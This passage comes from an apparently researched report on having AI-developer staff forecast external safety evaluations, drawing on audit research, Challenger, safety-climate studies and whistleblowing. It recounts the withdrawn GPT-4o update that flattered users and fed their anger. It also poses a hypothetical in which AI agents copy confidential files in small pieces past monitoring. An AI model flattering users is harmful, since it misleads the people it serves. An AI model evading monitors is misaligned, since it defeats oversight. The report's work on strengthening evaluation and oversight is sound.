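The split differs between countries. Porter and a colleague later compared New Zealand with the UK, in research summarised in *Audit expectation*, from ICAS, the Scottish institute of accountants. The gap was about as wide in both countries, but unreasonable expectations contributed most in the UK and deficient standards most in New Zealand. A further comparison, covering 55 possible duties, found that the gap had narrowed substantially in the UK and widened slightly in New Zealand, where it was now nearly 40% wider than in the UK. Porter's team attributed the British improvement to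 closer monitoring of auditors and wide public discussion of what audits involve, so the change was only partly about the auditors' own work.

For each of the 55 duties, the researchers asked whether auditors already had it, how well they performed it if they did, and whether they should have it. The researchers needed all three answers to assign a complaint to one of the three parts. Asking only whether respondents were satisfied with auditors would have mixed the parts together, as a single forecast of a finding does.

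ACCA divides the gap differently, into three parts. The knowledge gap is between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do, the performance gap is between what auditors do and what the rules require, and the evolution gap is between what the rules require and what the public wants. ACCA surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries to measure what the public knows and wants. Only 34% picked the correct description of an auditor's job, with national figures from 25% in the UK to 48% in Greece. For the performance gap, ACCA used regulators' inspections of completed audits, which are better evidence of poor work than public opinion.

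The audit profession has an interest in blaming the expectation gap on public ignorance. ACCA admits that some accountants have used the knowledge gap as an excuse to resist change, and it rejects that argument. ICAEW's *The audit expectation gap* (2021) reports that the international auditing standards board received 84 responses to its paper on the expectation gap. One respondent, a firm that advises pension funds, attacked the consultation's premise and asked the board to withdraw the paper.

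### Does explaining the audit help?

The studies that Quick reviewed found that education narrows the gap but doesn't close it. American students who took an auditing course changed some of their views about auditors' roles but still differed significantly from professional auditors. A course in Bangladesh also reduced the gap, but teaching students about accounting scandals gave them some new unreasonable expectations. Quick doubts that education could work on a large scale, because nobody can teach auditing to millions of investors, but an AI developer has only a few hundred forecasters to teach.

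The evidence on longer audit reports is more mixed. In a British study of MBA students, a longer report changed readers' views of the audit but also raised their expectations about matters the report didn't mention. An Australian study found that new wording removed some misunderstandings and created others. In a German experiment, auditors and users of accounts read either a traditional report or one that explained what auditors and managers are each responsible for. The explanation did not narrow the gap. In a more recent American study, readers thought an audit guaranteed less after reading about a "key audit matter", an issue the auditor considered especially important. *Bridging the Audit Expectation Gap*, a review of 35 articles from 2010 to 2025, traces the gap to technical, social and communicative factors, so better-written reports are unlikely to close it alone.

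People who know more about audits want less from them. In ACCA's survey, 46% of those who correctly described the auditor's job were satisfied with auditors' current responsibility for fraud, compared with 18% of those who thought auditors verify the accuracy of the accounts. This doesn't prove that learning about audits lowers people's demands, because better-informed people may differ in other ways, such as working in finance.

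### Why this research carries over only in part

The audit research measures what the public thinks of auditors, whereas an insider forecast is an employee's probability that evaluators will report something. The surveys therefore can't show how often employees misjudge an evaluator, and Porter's percentages don't apply to forecast errors. The surveys do provide a list of mistakes to look for.

Dennis (2010) points out in *What Do You Expect?* that writers on the audit expectation gap use "expect" for both a belief about what auditors do and a desire for them to do it. Teaching can correct a false belief, but if someone wants auditors to do more, the two sides have to argue about whether they should. ACCA asked people whether they agreed that "If auditors did their job as they should, we wouldn't have company failures". It treated the 55% who agreed as mistaken about current auditing standards,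 but some of them may have meant that auditors should have a bigger job.

An employee could misread a forecasting question as asking what should happen. When asked "Do you expect the red team to find this weakness?", they may answer yes because any competent red team should find it. The organiser should ask for the probability that the red team will report the weakness, and ask separately whether the evaluation ought to cover it.

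A forecaster can be an expert in the subject and still not know what the evaluators will do. In one of Quick's studies, professional investors were better than amateurs at recognising which financial information auditors had checked, but many in both groups thought that some unaudited information had been audited. People also tend to assume that auditors examine everything, when they often work from samples. An engineer could likewise assume that a red team will test every part of a safeguard.

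### Four reasons for a miss

Suppose employees give a 60% chance that an evaluator will report that the company's monitoring fails to notice AI agents copying confidential files in small pieces. The evaluator's report doesn't mention it. Apart from luck, there are four likely explanations:

| Reason for the miss | Closest part of Porter's gap | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff thought the evaluator would test this, but it was outside the scope | Unreasonable expectations | Compare the forecast with the agreed scope |
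| The standard that the evaluator applied omits the problem | Deficient standards | Read the standard and ask whether it should cover the problem |
| The evaluator should have found the flaw but did poor work | Deficient performance | Have a second team test the same version |
| The monitoring catches this kind of copying after all | None | Test it directly and watch for later incidents |

Only the last directly concerns how well the developer knows its own system. Porter's division doesn't include it because Porter studied opinions of auditors, not what the audited companies knew.

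The first two reasons are easy to confuse because in both cases the evaluator didn't look for the problem, but they need different remedies. If staff misunderstood the scope, the organiser can explain it better next time. If the standard leaves out a real danger, a better explanation will improve the forecasts but won't reduce the danger. A good score can therefore be as misleading as a bad one. For example, employees who know that nobody will test for slow copying can forecast a 2% chance of a finding and get an excellent Brier score.

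Staff can also miss in the other direction, giving 5% to a finding that then occurs. This usually looks worse for the developer, because the evaluator has shown a real problem. But an engineer who understood the system and knew about the flaw would also have answered 5% if they thought the testers would never look there. Occasionally the finding itself is wrong, for example because the testers used an outdated version or misread a log.

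A scope statement removes some of these explanations in advance. It should fit on one page and state which version the evaluators will test, for how long, with what access, under which standard, and what they will leave out. Readers of longer audit reports sometimes formed new misunderstandings, so the organiser should also check that employees understand the statement. Two or three factual questions are enough, such as "Will the evaluators test the monitoring of agents used only inside the company?" If employees who answer incorrectly also give much higher forecasts, the organiser has found a misunderstanding before the evaluation starts.

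Evaluators should report one of three results for each question: tested and found, tested and not found, or not tested. The organiser can then leave "not tested" questions out of the scores but record them as gaps in the evaluation. The three categories are needed because evaluators often have limited access and companies may redact the published report, so the absence of a published finding doesn't show that anyone tested for the problem.

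### Separate questions for the flaw and the finding

A better way to separate knowledge of the system from knowledge of the evaluator is to ask every employee two questions:

1. How likely is it that the flaw exists in the version under test?
2. If it exists, how likely are the evaluators to find and report it?

Ignoring mistaken findings, the probability of a finding is the product of the two answers:

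P(finding) = P(flaw exists) × P(evaluators report it, if it exists)

Two invented engineers, Maria and Jonas, show what a single question would hide.

| | Flaw exists | Evaluators report it, if it exists | Chance of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 75% | 40% | 30% |
| Jonas | 40% | 75% | 30% |

If asked only about the finding, Maria and Jonas would both answer 30% and get the same Brier score whatever happened. But Maria thinks the company probably has a serious weakness and the evaluators will probably miss it. Managers who hear this should look for the weakness themselves. Jonas is less worried and trusts the evaluators to determine whether there is a weakness, so if managers hear his view, it makes more sense to wait for the report.

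The first question is harder to score than the second because a demonstration can confirm that a flaw existed, but testing cannot prove that there was none. The organiser can instead ask whether anyone will demonstrate the flaw within a year of the evaluation. The evidence could come from a later red team, the company's own tests, a repair record or an incident after release. AI developers replace their models quickly, and people tend to stop attacking models no longer in use, so the company should keep a copy of the tested version and have someone continue testing it. Otherwise the answer will often be "no" only because nobody looked for the flaw.

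The company can roughly measure how good the evaluators are by having a second team examine the same version without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the first team finds eight flaws and the second finds six, with three flaws on both lists. The first team found three of the second team's six flaws, or 50%, and the second found three of the first team's eight, or about 38%. Both rates probably overstate the share of all flaws that each team finds, because easy flaws are the most likely to appear on both lists. The company could also plant a few known flaws and count how many the evaluators find, though a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

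If one of these checks suggests that the evaluators find about half of the flaws in their scope, Maria's 40% was reasonable and Jonas's 75% was too high. Jonas would have misjudged the evaluators, but his view of the system could still be right.

The comparison group of outsiders also helps explain a wrong forecast, provided that it gets the same scope statement and questions as staff. If both groups gave a finding a 70% chance and the evaluators tested for it but didn't find it, the staff's error probably didn't come from anything specific to the company. Both groups may have overrated the evaluators or shared a mistaken belief about this type of safeguard. If staff gave the finding 10%, outsiders gave it 50% and it occurred, this suggests that staff were overconfident in their own system, although one such case is weak evidence.

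### How much could be luck?

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts will sometimes look bad. Suppose employees give a 20% chance to each of ten unrelated findings, and 20% is exactly right. On average two will occur. The probability that exactly k occur comes from the binomial formula:

P(k findings) = C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k findings out of ten. The formula gives 10.7% for no findings, 26.8% for one, 30.2% for two and 20.1% for three. These add up to about 88%, leaving a 12% chance of four or more. A developer that sees four of the ten findings occur, twice as many as its staff forecast, may therefore have been unlucky. If it ran a round like this every quarter with flawless forecasters, it would have a 40% chance of at least one result this bad within a year.

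Even when the staff's probabilities are exactly right, there is a 10.7% chance that none of the ten findings occurs, so managers who see this result may be wrong to conclude that their staff worry too much.

The same proportion is much stronger evidence in a larger sample. If employees correctly give 20% to each of twenty unrelated findings, eight or more will occur only 3% of the time. That 3% is the chance of such a result if the forecasts were right, not the chance that they were right. How much to suspect the forecasts also depends on how accurate the staff's past forecasts have been.

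Small samples also hide overconfidence. Suppose staff give each of twenty possible findings a 20% chance, the true chance is 40%, and the company treats eight or more findings as a sign that its forecasts were too low. Eight is then the average result, but the count will fall below eight about 42% of the time, and the company will wrongly conclude that its forecasts were acceptable. With fifty unrelated possible findings and a threshold of sixteen, the company would reach the threshold 90% of the time if the true chance were 40%, and only 3% of the time if its forecasts were accurate. At five questions per evaluation and the pace of outside work at Anthropic in 2026, collecting fifty forecasts would take about twenty months.

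### Findings that share a cause

These calculations assume that the findings are unrelated, which is rarely true within one evaluation. If ten safeguards rely on the same filter, a bug in the filter can make most of them fail together.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the filter has a bug. With the bug, each safeguard fails half the time. Without it, each fails 10% of the time. The average chance of failure is still 20% (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1), so a forecast of 20% for each safeguard is perfectly calibrated. But the chance of a bad result is much higher than before:

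| | Findings unrelated | Findings share the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more out of ten | 12% | 22% |
| Eight or more out of twenty | 3% | 22% |

When the findings all depend on the same filter, asking twenty questions instead of ten doesn't reduce the role of luck. Almost all of the bad results come from cases where that filter has a bug, and the extra questions are still about the same filter.

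Statisticians use a simple formula for the number of unrelated findings that would provide as much evidence about the average rate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of findings and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, about 0.19 in the example. Ten findings are then worth about 3.7 unrelated ones, and twenty only about 4.4. Even an unlimited number of questions about these safeguards would be worth no more than 5.3.

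Organisers won't know ρ exactly, but they can sort the findings by likely cause before the evaluation and report the number of groups along with the number of findings. A developer learns more from five questions about five separate systems than from twenty about one filter. Using several evaluators over the year reduces the effect of a single good or bad tester. If eight findings come from one bug, the company should still take the bug seriously, but it has only one surprise to explain.

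### A clean report after a worried forecast

A clean report is evidence against a flaw only to the extent that the evaluators would have found it. Suppose Maria and Jonas are both right about their two probabilities and the evaluators report nothing. Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance that the flaw exists:

P(flaw | clean report) = P(flaw) × (1 − d) / (P(flaw) × (1 − d) + 1 − P(flaw))

Here d is the chance that the evaluators would report the flaw if it existed. For Maria, the result is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%. For Jonas, it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60), or about 14%. After the same clean report, Jonas should think the flaw is unlikely, but Maria should still think it probably exists. If the evaluators never tested for the flaw, d is zero and Maria's estimate should stay at 75%.

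Managers who treat the report as a refutation will therefore sometimes stop investigating a problem that is still more likely than not to be real. But a worried employee could use the same reasoning to dismiss every clean report. The two-question method limits this if employees record both answers before the evaluation. Someone who gave the evaluators a 90% chance of finding a flaw can't fairly say afterwards that the evaluators were unlikely to find it.

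Someone who always gives the evaluators a low chance of finding a flaw is harder to prove wrong, and only later evidence can show whether the worry was justified. If Maria gives a 75% chance to each of ten unrelated flaws, and two years of serious testing confirm only one, managers should trust her next warning less. If the tests confirm seven, Maria was well calibrated and the evaluators' clean reports were misleading, even though her forecasts of the flaws would have looked badly wrong when the reports came out.

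## Do unheard staff concerns come before safety failures?

Managers have reason to investigate a warning like Maria's only if employees often know about dangers before management acts on them. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A member of the official inquiry found that NASA's engineers and managers had very different ideas of the risk. But a sociologist who later studied the decision to launch concluded that the engineers closest to the problem had come to accept the danger too.

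### What the engineers told the Challenger inquiry

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the inquiry and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

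Engineers also disagreed with one another. For the shuttle's main engines alone, Feynman heard four estimates of the chance of a failure:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

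Feynman collected some of these figures in informal interviews after the accident, when people may have been gloomier than before. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had firmer evidence for his estimate of the risk from the solid-fuel booster rockets, because he based it on 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

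Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figures. The managers may have wanted to reassure the government to keep the shuttle funded, or they may have believed what they said, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. Only the second explanation is a case of unheard concerns, because in the first the managers publicly gave a number they didn't believe.

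The shuttle's flight record could not have settled the argument before the accident. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, and the chance of this was 79% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight. The managers would have had a slightly better Brier score than the engineers on those flights. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two is 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

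The alarm described earlier would not have gone off either, because the two estimates were only one percentage point apart, even though one was 1,000 times as high as the other. For rare disasters, an organiser should compare estimates by their ratio instead of their difference, or ask about warning signs that occur more often, such as damage that inspectors find after a flight.

### Had the engineers accepted the risk too?

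The Challenger accident began in a joint of one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to hold back hot gas. The gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Feynman compared flying again under these conditions to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort because the first shot didn't go off.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that comparison. No one was playing Russian roulette, Vaughan wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers were convinced that it was safe to fly because they had analysed the damage and later flights had come back safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people inside an organisation gradually come to accept a departure from the rules or the design. According to a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, the belief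 that the joints were an acceptable risk was dominant among "the managers and engineers working most closely" on them. Vaughan's later article *System Effects* adds that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so a damaged seal didn't stand out as it does in hindsight.

If Vaughan is right, a staff forecast in 1985 would have shown no gap between engineers and managers. Both groups would have thought it quite likely that inspectors would find O-ring damage after the next flight, and both would have said that no joint would fail completely.

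Engineers warned before Challenger's last launch that the weather was too cold, but they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. So the managers heard this concern and overruled it. The warning also came late, and a survey a month earlier would have missed it. An organiser can reduce this problem by letting employees change their forecasts until the evaluation starts.

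Feynman and Vaughan can both be partly right, because they were describing different people. The most worried people in Feynman's account worked at some distance from the hardware. Rocketdyne's engineers, who built the engines, put the risk about 33 times lower than the engineers at Marshall did. In Google's market, project members likewise bet optimistically, and more distant engineers corrected them. Ullian based his estimate on the record of other rockets, so he did what a comparison group would do in a staff forecast. When a whole team has got used to a danger, the useful comparison is between the company's forecasts and those of informed outsiders.

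An organization can loosen its standards until an honest forecast sounds reassuring even though the problem remains. Feynman described this happening with cracked turbine blades in the space shuttle's engines. The original rule let NASA use an engine for a certain time if two test engines had run twice as long without failing. NASA later applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. When cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the safety margin. Finally, some people argued that only a broken blade, not a cracked one, counted as a failure. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and an engineer who expected more cracks could truthfully have forecast no failures. An AI developer that repeats a forecasting question from year to year should therefore record every change in the question's wording.

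The problem did not affect all of NASA. Feynman gave the checking of the shuttle's software the highest rating for quality. A separate group tested the programs as a customer would, and staff treated any error found at that stage as very serious. A single figure for safety culture at NASA would have averaged the software staff with the staff responsible for the engines and boosters.

### Safety surveys and later accidents

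Challenger can't show how often worried employees are right, because nobody holds an inquiry into engineers' concerns after a safe flight. To measure this, researchers need to question employees at many workplaces and record what happens afterwards. They have done this most often with surveys of safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of the safety policies, procedures and practices where they work.

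Many of these studies compared a survey with accidents that had already happened. This is weak evidence that surveys predict accidents, since an accident can lower people's opinion of their employer's safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies, separated the two directions. In 11 studies that measured the safety climate of a group or site first and injuries afterwards, the correlation was −0.22 (−0.24 after correcting for unreliable survey answers), so workplaces with a better climate later had fewer injuries. In ten studies in which the injuries came first, the corrected correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.29. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found a stronger correlation when climate was measured first, so it isn't clear which direction is stronger.

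A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in injuries. The study gives no false-alarm rate, but we can estimate one by assuming that both climate and injuries follow a bell curve. About 34% of the sites in the worst quarter for climate would then also be in the worst quarter for injuries, compared with 25% by chance. If a climate score in the worst quarter counted as an alarm, the survey would flag 34% of the quarter of sites with the most injuries, and its false-alarm rate among the other sites would be 22%.

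If staff forecasts were only as good as a safety-climate survey, an alarm would raise the chance of a hidden problem from 10% to about 15%, compared with 31% for the hypothetical alarm in the first section. Forecasts of named findings may do better than a survey because they are more specific, but nobody has shown this.

Some of the details matter for anyone designing a staff forecast:

- The strength of the relationship varied a lot between studies, and in some workplaces it may have been zero or even reversed.
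- The longer the period over which researchers counted injuries, the weaker the relationship became, probably because conditions changed. Survey results at an AI developer that replaces its models every few months may go out of date even faster.
- Of the separate topics in the surveys, employees' view of managers' commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor, with a corrected correlation of −0.30.
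- Official injury counts are unreliable. American government auditors suggested that employees may leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly for fear of punishment. If people at the worst workplaces hide the most injuries, these studies understate how well the surveys predict.

Surveys can also predict accidents more serious than falls and cuts. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) matched the survey answers of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one international manufacturer to its records of chemical releases, fires and property damage. Sites where employees said routine housekeeping was good had fewer of the more serious releases the following year (a correlation of −0.42), as did sites where employees said problems were promptly corrected (−0.29). Most of the other ten statements in the survey had little relation to releases, including the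 one employees agreed with most, that the site takes every safety incident seriously and investigates it.

Some of these results could be luck. The researchers calculated 96 correlations for releases alone, and seven passed the usual test of significance, when about five would do so by chance. But six of the seven involved the two statements about housekeeping and prompt correction, and chance results would probably be more scattered. Both statements also describe things an employee sees every day, so at an AI developer, asking an engineer whether the last reported bypass still works is likely to be more informative than asking whether the company takes safety seriously. The worst accidents, with damage above $150,000, were too rare to analyse.

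### Do staff see more than their managers?

None of these results compares employees with managers, but two American hospital studies come closer. *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* (Singer, Falwell and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 18,361 people at 92 hospitals. Frontline workers gave answers indicating a safety problem 1.4 times as often as senior managers did, a difference of 4.8 percentage points, and supervisors fell in between. The hospitals with the widest gap between managers and frontline staff tended to have the worst safety climates overall.

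The follow-up, *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* (Singer and colleagues, 2009), compared a 2004 survey of safety climate at 91 hospitals with 2005 Medicare records of events that may have harmed patients. Patients had a lower risk of such events where frontline staff rated safety climate more highly, but senior managers' ratings did not predict the risk. This is probably the best systematic evidence for the premise of the staff-forecast proposal, but it is weaker than it seems because each hospital has few senior managers. Their average rating is therefore noisier and would predict less well even if they knew as much as frontline staff.

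Frontline staff can also misjudge themselves. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in 2013. A few weeks later, one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The squadron had rated itself as very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in deciding when to break rules, and the accident investigators named both as causes. Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* had earlier compared a 2003 survey on the Norwegian oil and gas platform Snorre Alpha with the investigations of a gas blowout there in 2004. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, that survey had also been misleading.

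Like Challenger, these are single accidents, so they are selective evidence. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members answered the survey, and the investigators knew there had been an accident. The crews and the investigators also had different standards, since crews thought breaking a rule for safety's sake was a sign of maturity, while the investigators thought crews were not allowed to break rules at all.

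The survey contained a warning, but the analysis hid it. The researchers described the squadron's culture by the most common answer to each question. On one question, 32% of respondents said that people also broke rules to gain an operational advantage. A median forecast can hide a minority view in the same way.

### Employee reviews and corporate misconduct

Employees also describe their companies in anonymous reviews on the website Glassdoor, which managers don't control. *Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2021) tested whether the text of these reviews could predict corporate misconduct. Campbell and Shang identified words that were more common in reviews of companies that later broke the law or regulations than in reviews of similar companies that did not. They then used those words to predict violations in data they had not used to choose the words. The study covered more than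 4,000 public companies between 2008 and 2016 and a vocabulary of over 11,500 words, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*.

The wording of Glassdoor reviews improved predictions of misconduct that already accounted for a company's size, performance, press coverage, industry and past violations. It added information beyond Glassdoor's ratings and worked best for longer-term risks at companies with little history of misconduct. This matters for a new AI developer, which has little past record to judge it by. Reviewers mostly described pressure at work, their bosses, and how the company paid and promoted people, so they could give a warning without accusing anyone.

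Campbell and Shang's summary doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many companies with worrying reviews had no violations. They also measured misconduct by recorded violations, so undetected misconduct counted as good behaviour.

Which employees know about a problem depends on the kind of problem. In a study of accounting fraud and similar financial misconduct, employees' overall ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations during the misconduct, before it became public. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports that the fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the company's headquarters state, and those more likely to be managers. At the hospitals, by contrast, frontline staff's views were more informative. A developer should therefore ask engineers about weak safeguards, but people near the top may know more about pressure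 to release a model early.

### Why more complaints can be a good sign

A company whose employees often report wrongdoing doesn't necessarily have more of it. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports from over 1,000 American public companies and found that companies that used their internal hotlines more had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

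In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two professors gave figures from an earlier draft. When hotline use was one standard deviation higher, a company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Employees at companies with higher hotline use did not make more reports to regulators.

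These differences are modest, and the hotlines may not have caused them. Companies with busy hotlines were also older and more profitable, and NAVEX's *Research: Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies* notes that fast-growing companies and those with signs of misstated earnings used hotlines less. NAVEX sells hotlines and supplied the data. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* explains that the measure of hotline use included the number of reports, how much detail employees gave and how often managers followed up. A company that collects complaints and ignores them should therefore not expect the same benefit. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), which describes a laboratory experiment, warns that a hotline can even make a company with widespread misconduct look well behaved.

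A little arithmetic explains how more reports can go with fewer problems:

number of reports = number of problems × share that staff notice and report

Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 10% of them, while another has 40 and its staff report half. The first company gets 10 reports and the second gets 20, but the first has 90 problems that managers haven't heard about and the second has 20.

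Pessimistic forecasts have the same ambiguity. Suppose red teams get past 45% of the safeguards at each of two developers. Staff at the first forecast 45%, and staff at the second, who are more guarded, forecast 15%. Judged by forecasts alone, the first developer would seem to be in worse shape, although its employees are telling managers the truth. A regulator that penalised developers for their staff's pessimism would give them a reason to encourage optimism.

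For the same reason, a rise in pessimism may be good news if it follows an effort to win employees' trust. Forecasts have an advantage over hotline reports because they can eventually be compared with the result of an external evaluation. If staff lower their forecast of the evaluators' success rate from 45% to 20% and the actual rate falls too, the safeguards have probably improved. If the evaluators still succeed 45% of the time, staff have become either complacent or less candid.

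### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest documented case at an AI developer is an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had changed several things at once, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that together the changes weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally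 calls "vibe checks", said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI chose not to hold back the update because of this feeling alone, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when the numbers look good, and to start testing for sycophancy before releases.

The people deciding on the release heard the testers' concern but gave it less weight than the test results, much as NASA's managers did with the warning about cold weather. The testers also hadn't identified the problem. OpenAI says the testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

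A forecast might have helped by turning "slightly off" into a number. A narrow question about flattery would have helped only if somebody had thought to ask it, so the question would have needed to be broad, such as whether the company would withdraw the update within a month because of how the model behaved. A tester could have answered 25% without being able to explain why, and managers who expected 2% would have had a reason to delay.

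This case doesn't show how often testers raise false alarms. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but in its account it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that then caused no trouble. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

In 2024, three people told reporters that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date. According to Sun Journal, the company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Nobody has reported such a catastrophe from the model, but the staff may still have been right that the testing was too hurried, since a poor test of a safe model does no visible harm. Anyone who collects only cases like the 2025 update would leave this one out.

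No account from 2026 seems to show staff unease before a failure as clearly as OpenAI's does. In July, outside experts said that an OpenAI model used inside the company might have crossed one of the company's own red lines. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI said the model appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of a "critical" cybersecurity capability. The company's policy requires certain safeguards at that level before development continues. These were outsiders' opinions, and it isn't publicly known what OpenAI's staff had expected.

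Anthropic's April survey, described earlier, is closer to the proposal. A minority of respondents rated the model more highly than the company did, but no later evaluation has settled whether they were right.

### Which patterns would point to a weak safety culture?

A forecast gap in one evaluation is poor evidence about culture. The hospital surveys suggest that senior managers are usually more optimistic than their staff, so a developer should first measure its usual gap. A gap that stays at about ten points while neither side is much more accurate is probably normal. A team that is always more pessimistic than the others may have the riskiest work.

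Patterns over several evaluations say more, especially when they include what managers did after earlier results.

| Pattern | Why it could mean a weak safety culture | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forecast more findings than managers do and prove more accurate, but official estimates don't change | Managers learn neither from staff nor from results | There were few findings, or they shared a cause | Count unrelated findings and look at the next official estimates |
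| Staff correctly forecast the same finding again and again | The company knows about the weakness and leaves it in place | The repair is slow, or the company has openly accepted a minor risk | Look for a dated decision with a reason and a named owner |
| Staff and managers both forecast few findings, and outsiders correctly forecast many | The whole company has got used to the danger | Evaluators used a new method that outsiders happened to know about | See whether familiar methods also succeed |
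| Forecasts become more reassuring, but findings remain as common | Staff have become complacent or less candid | Evaluators have improved as fast as the safeguards | Repeat an old test on the new system |
| The team that built a safeguard stops answering after a bad result | Team members are afraid, or think that answering is pointless | The team is busy or has just changed members | Compare its response rate in unrelated surveys |

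The first pattern is the most telling because it distinguishes managers who didn't know from managers who refuse to learn. Suppose managers give each of ten unrelated findings a 10% chance, staff give each 45%, and four occur. If the managers' estimates were right, the chance of four or more would be only about 1%. The managers were badly wrong, but they may not have known what their staff knew. If they now talk to the staff and raise their next estimates, the forecasts have worked. If they give 10% to the next ten similar findings without having fixed anything, they can no longer reasonably plead ignorance.

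Feynman found an example of the second pattern in the shuttle's temperature sensors. Eighteen months after some of them failed, NASA was still using the same sensors, and it had to cancel a launch because two failed at once. It still used one of the unreliable sensors on the next flight. Any engineer could have forecast another failure. The forecast would have been evidence that the engineers did not expect anyone to replace the sensors, rather than new evidence about the sensors themselves.

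Employees' view of managers' commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor of injuries, so a developer could follow each question about a finding with a second one: "If the evaluators report this weakness, will the company repair it before release?" Both answers can be checked later. If most engineers put the chance of a repair at 20% and the managers put it at 90%, the repair records will show which group's forecasts were more accurate.

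## Would staff who fear retaliation say what they expect?

An engineer who gives a weakness only a 20% chance of being fixed is criticising the managers who would have to order the fix, and those managers may decide the engineer's pay, projects and promotion. Forecasting a high chance of a bad finding is similarly risky, because it means predicting that colleagues' work will fail, and it may delay a release that colleagues with shares in the company are counting on.

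Leaving names off the answers may not be enough to protect staff. Suppose only four people know that the company's monitoring misses files copied in small pieces. If one anonymous forecast gives a 90% chance of an external finding about this and all the others give less than 30%, managers have four people to suspect. A forecast is more useful when it draws on something few employees know, but it is also easier to trace.

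### How AI developers have treated critics

The best-documented case is OpenAI's former exit agreement. Willison (2024) quotes a Vox report that the agreement forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to admit that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake.

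OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox report. It released most former employees from the ban on criticism, though Quartz reported an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticize each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the company's message to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". Kokotajlo had no such assurance when he refused to sign.

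The ban would not have stopped an employee from answering an internal survey. But employees are likely to judge a new promise of confidentiality partly by how the company treated earlier critics.

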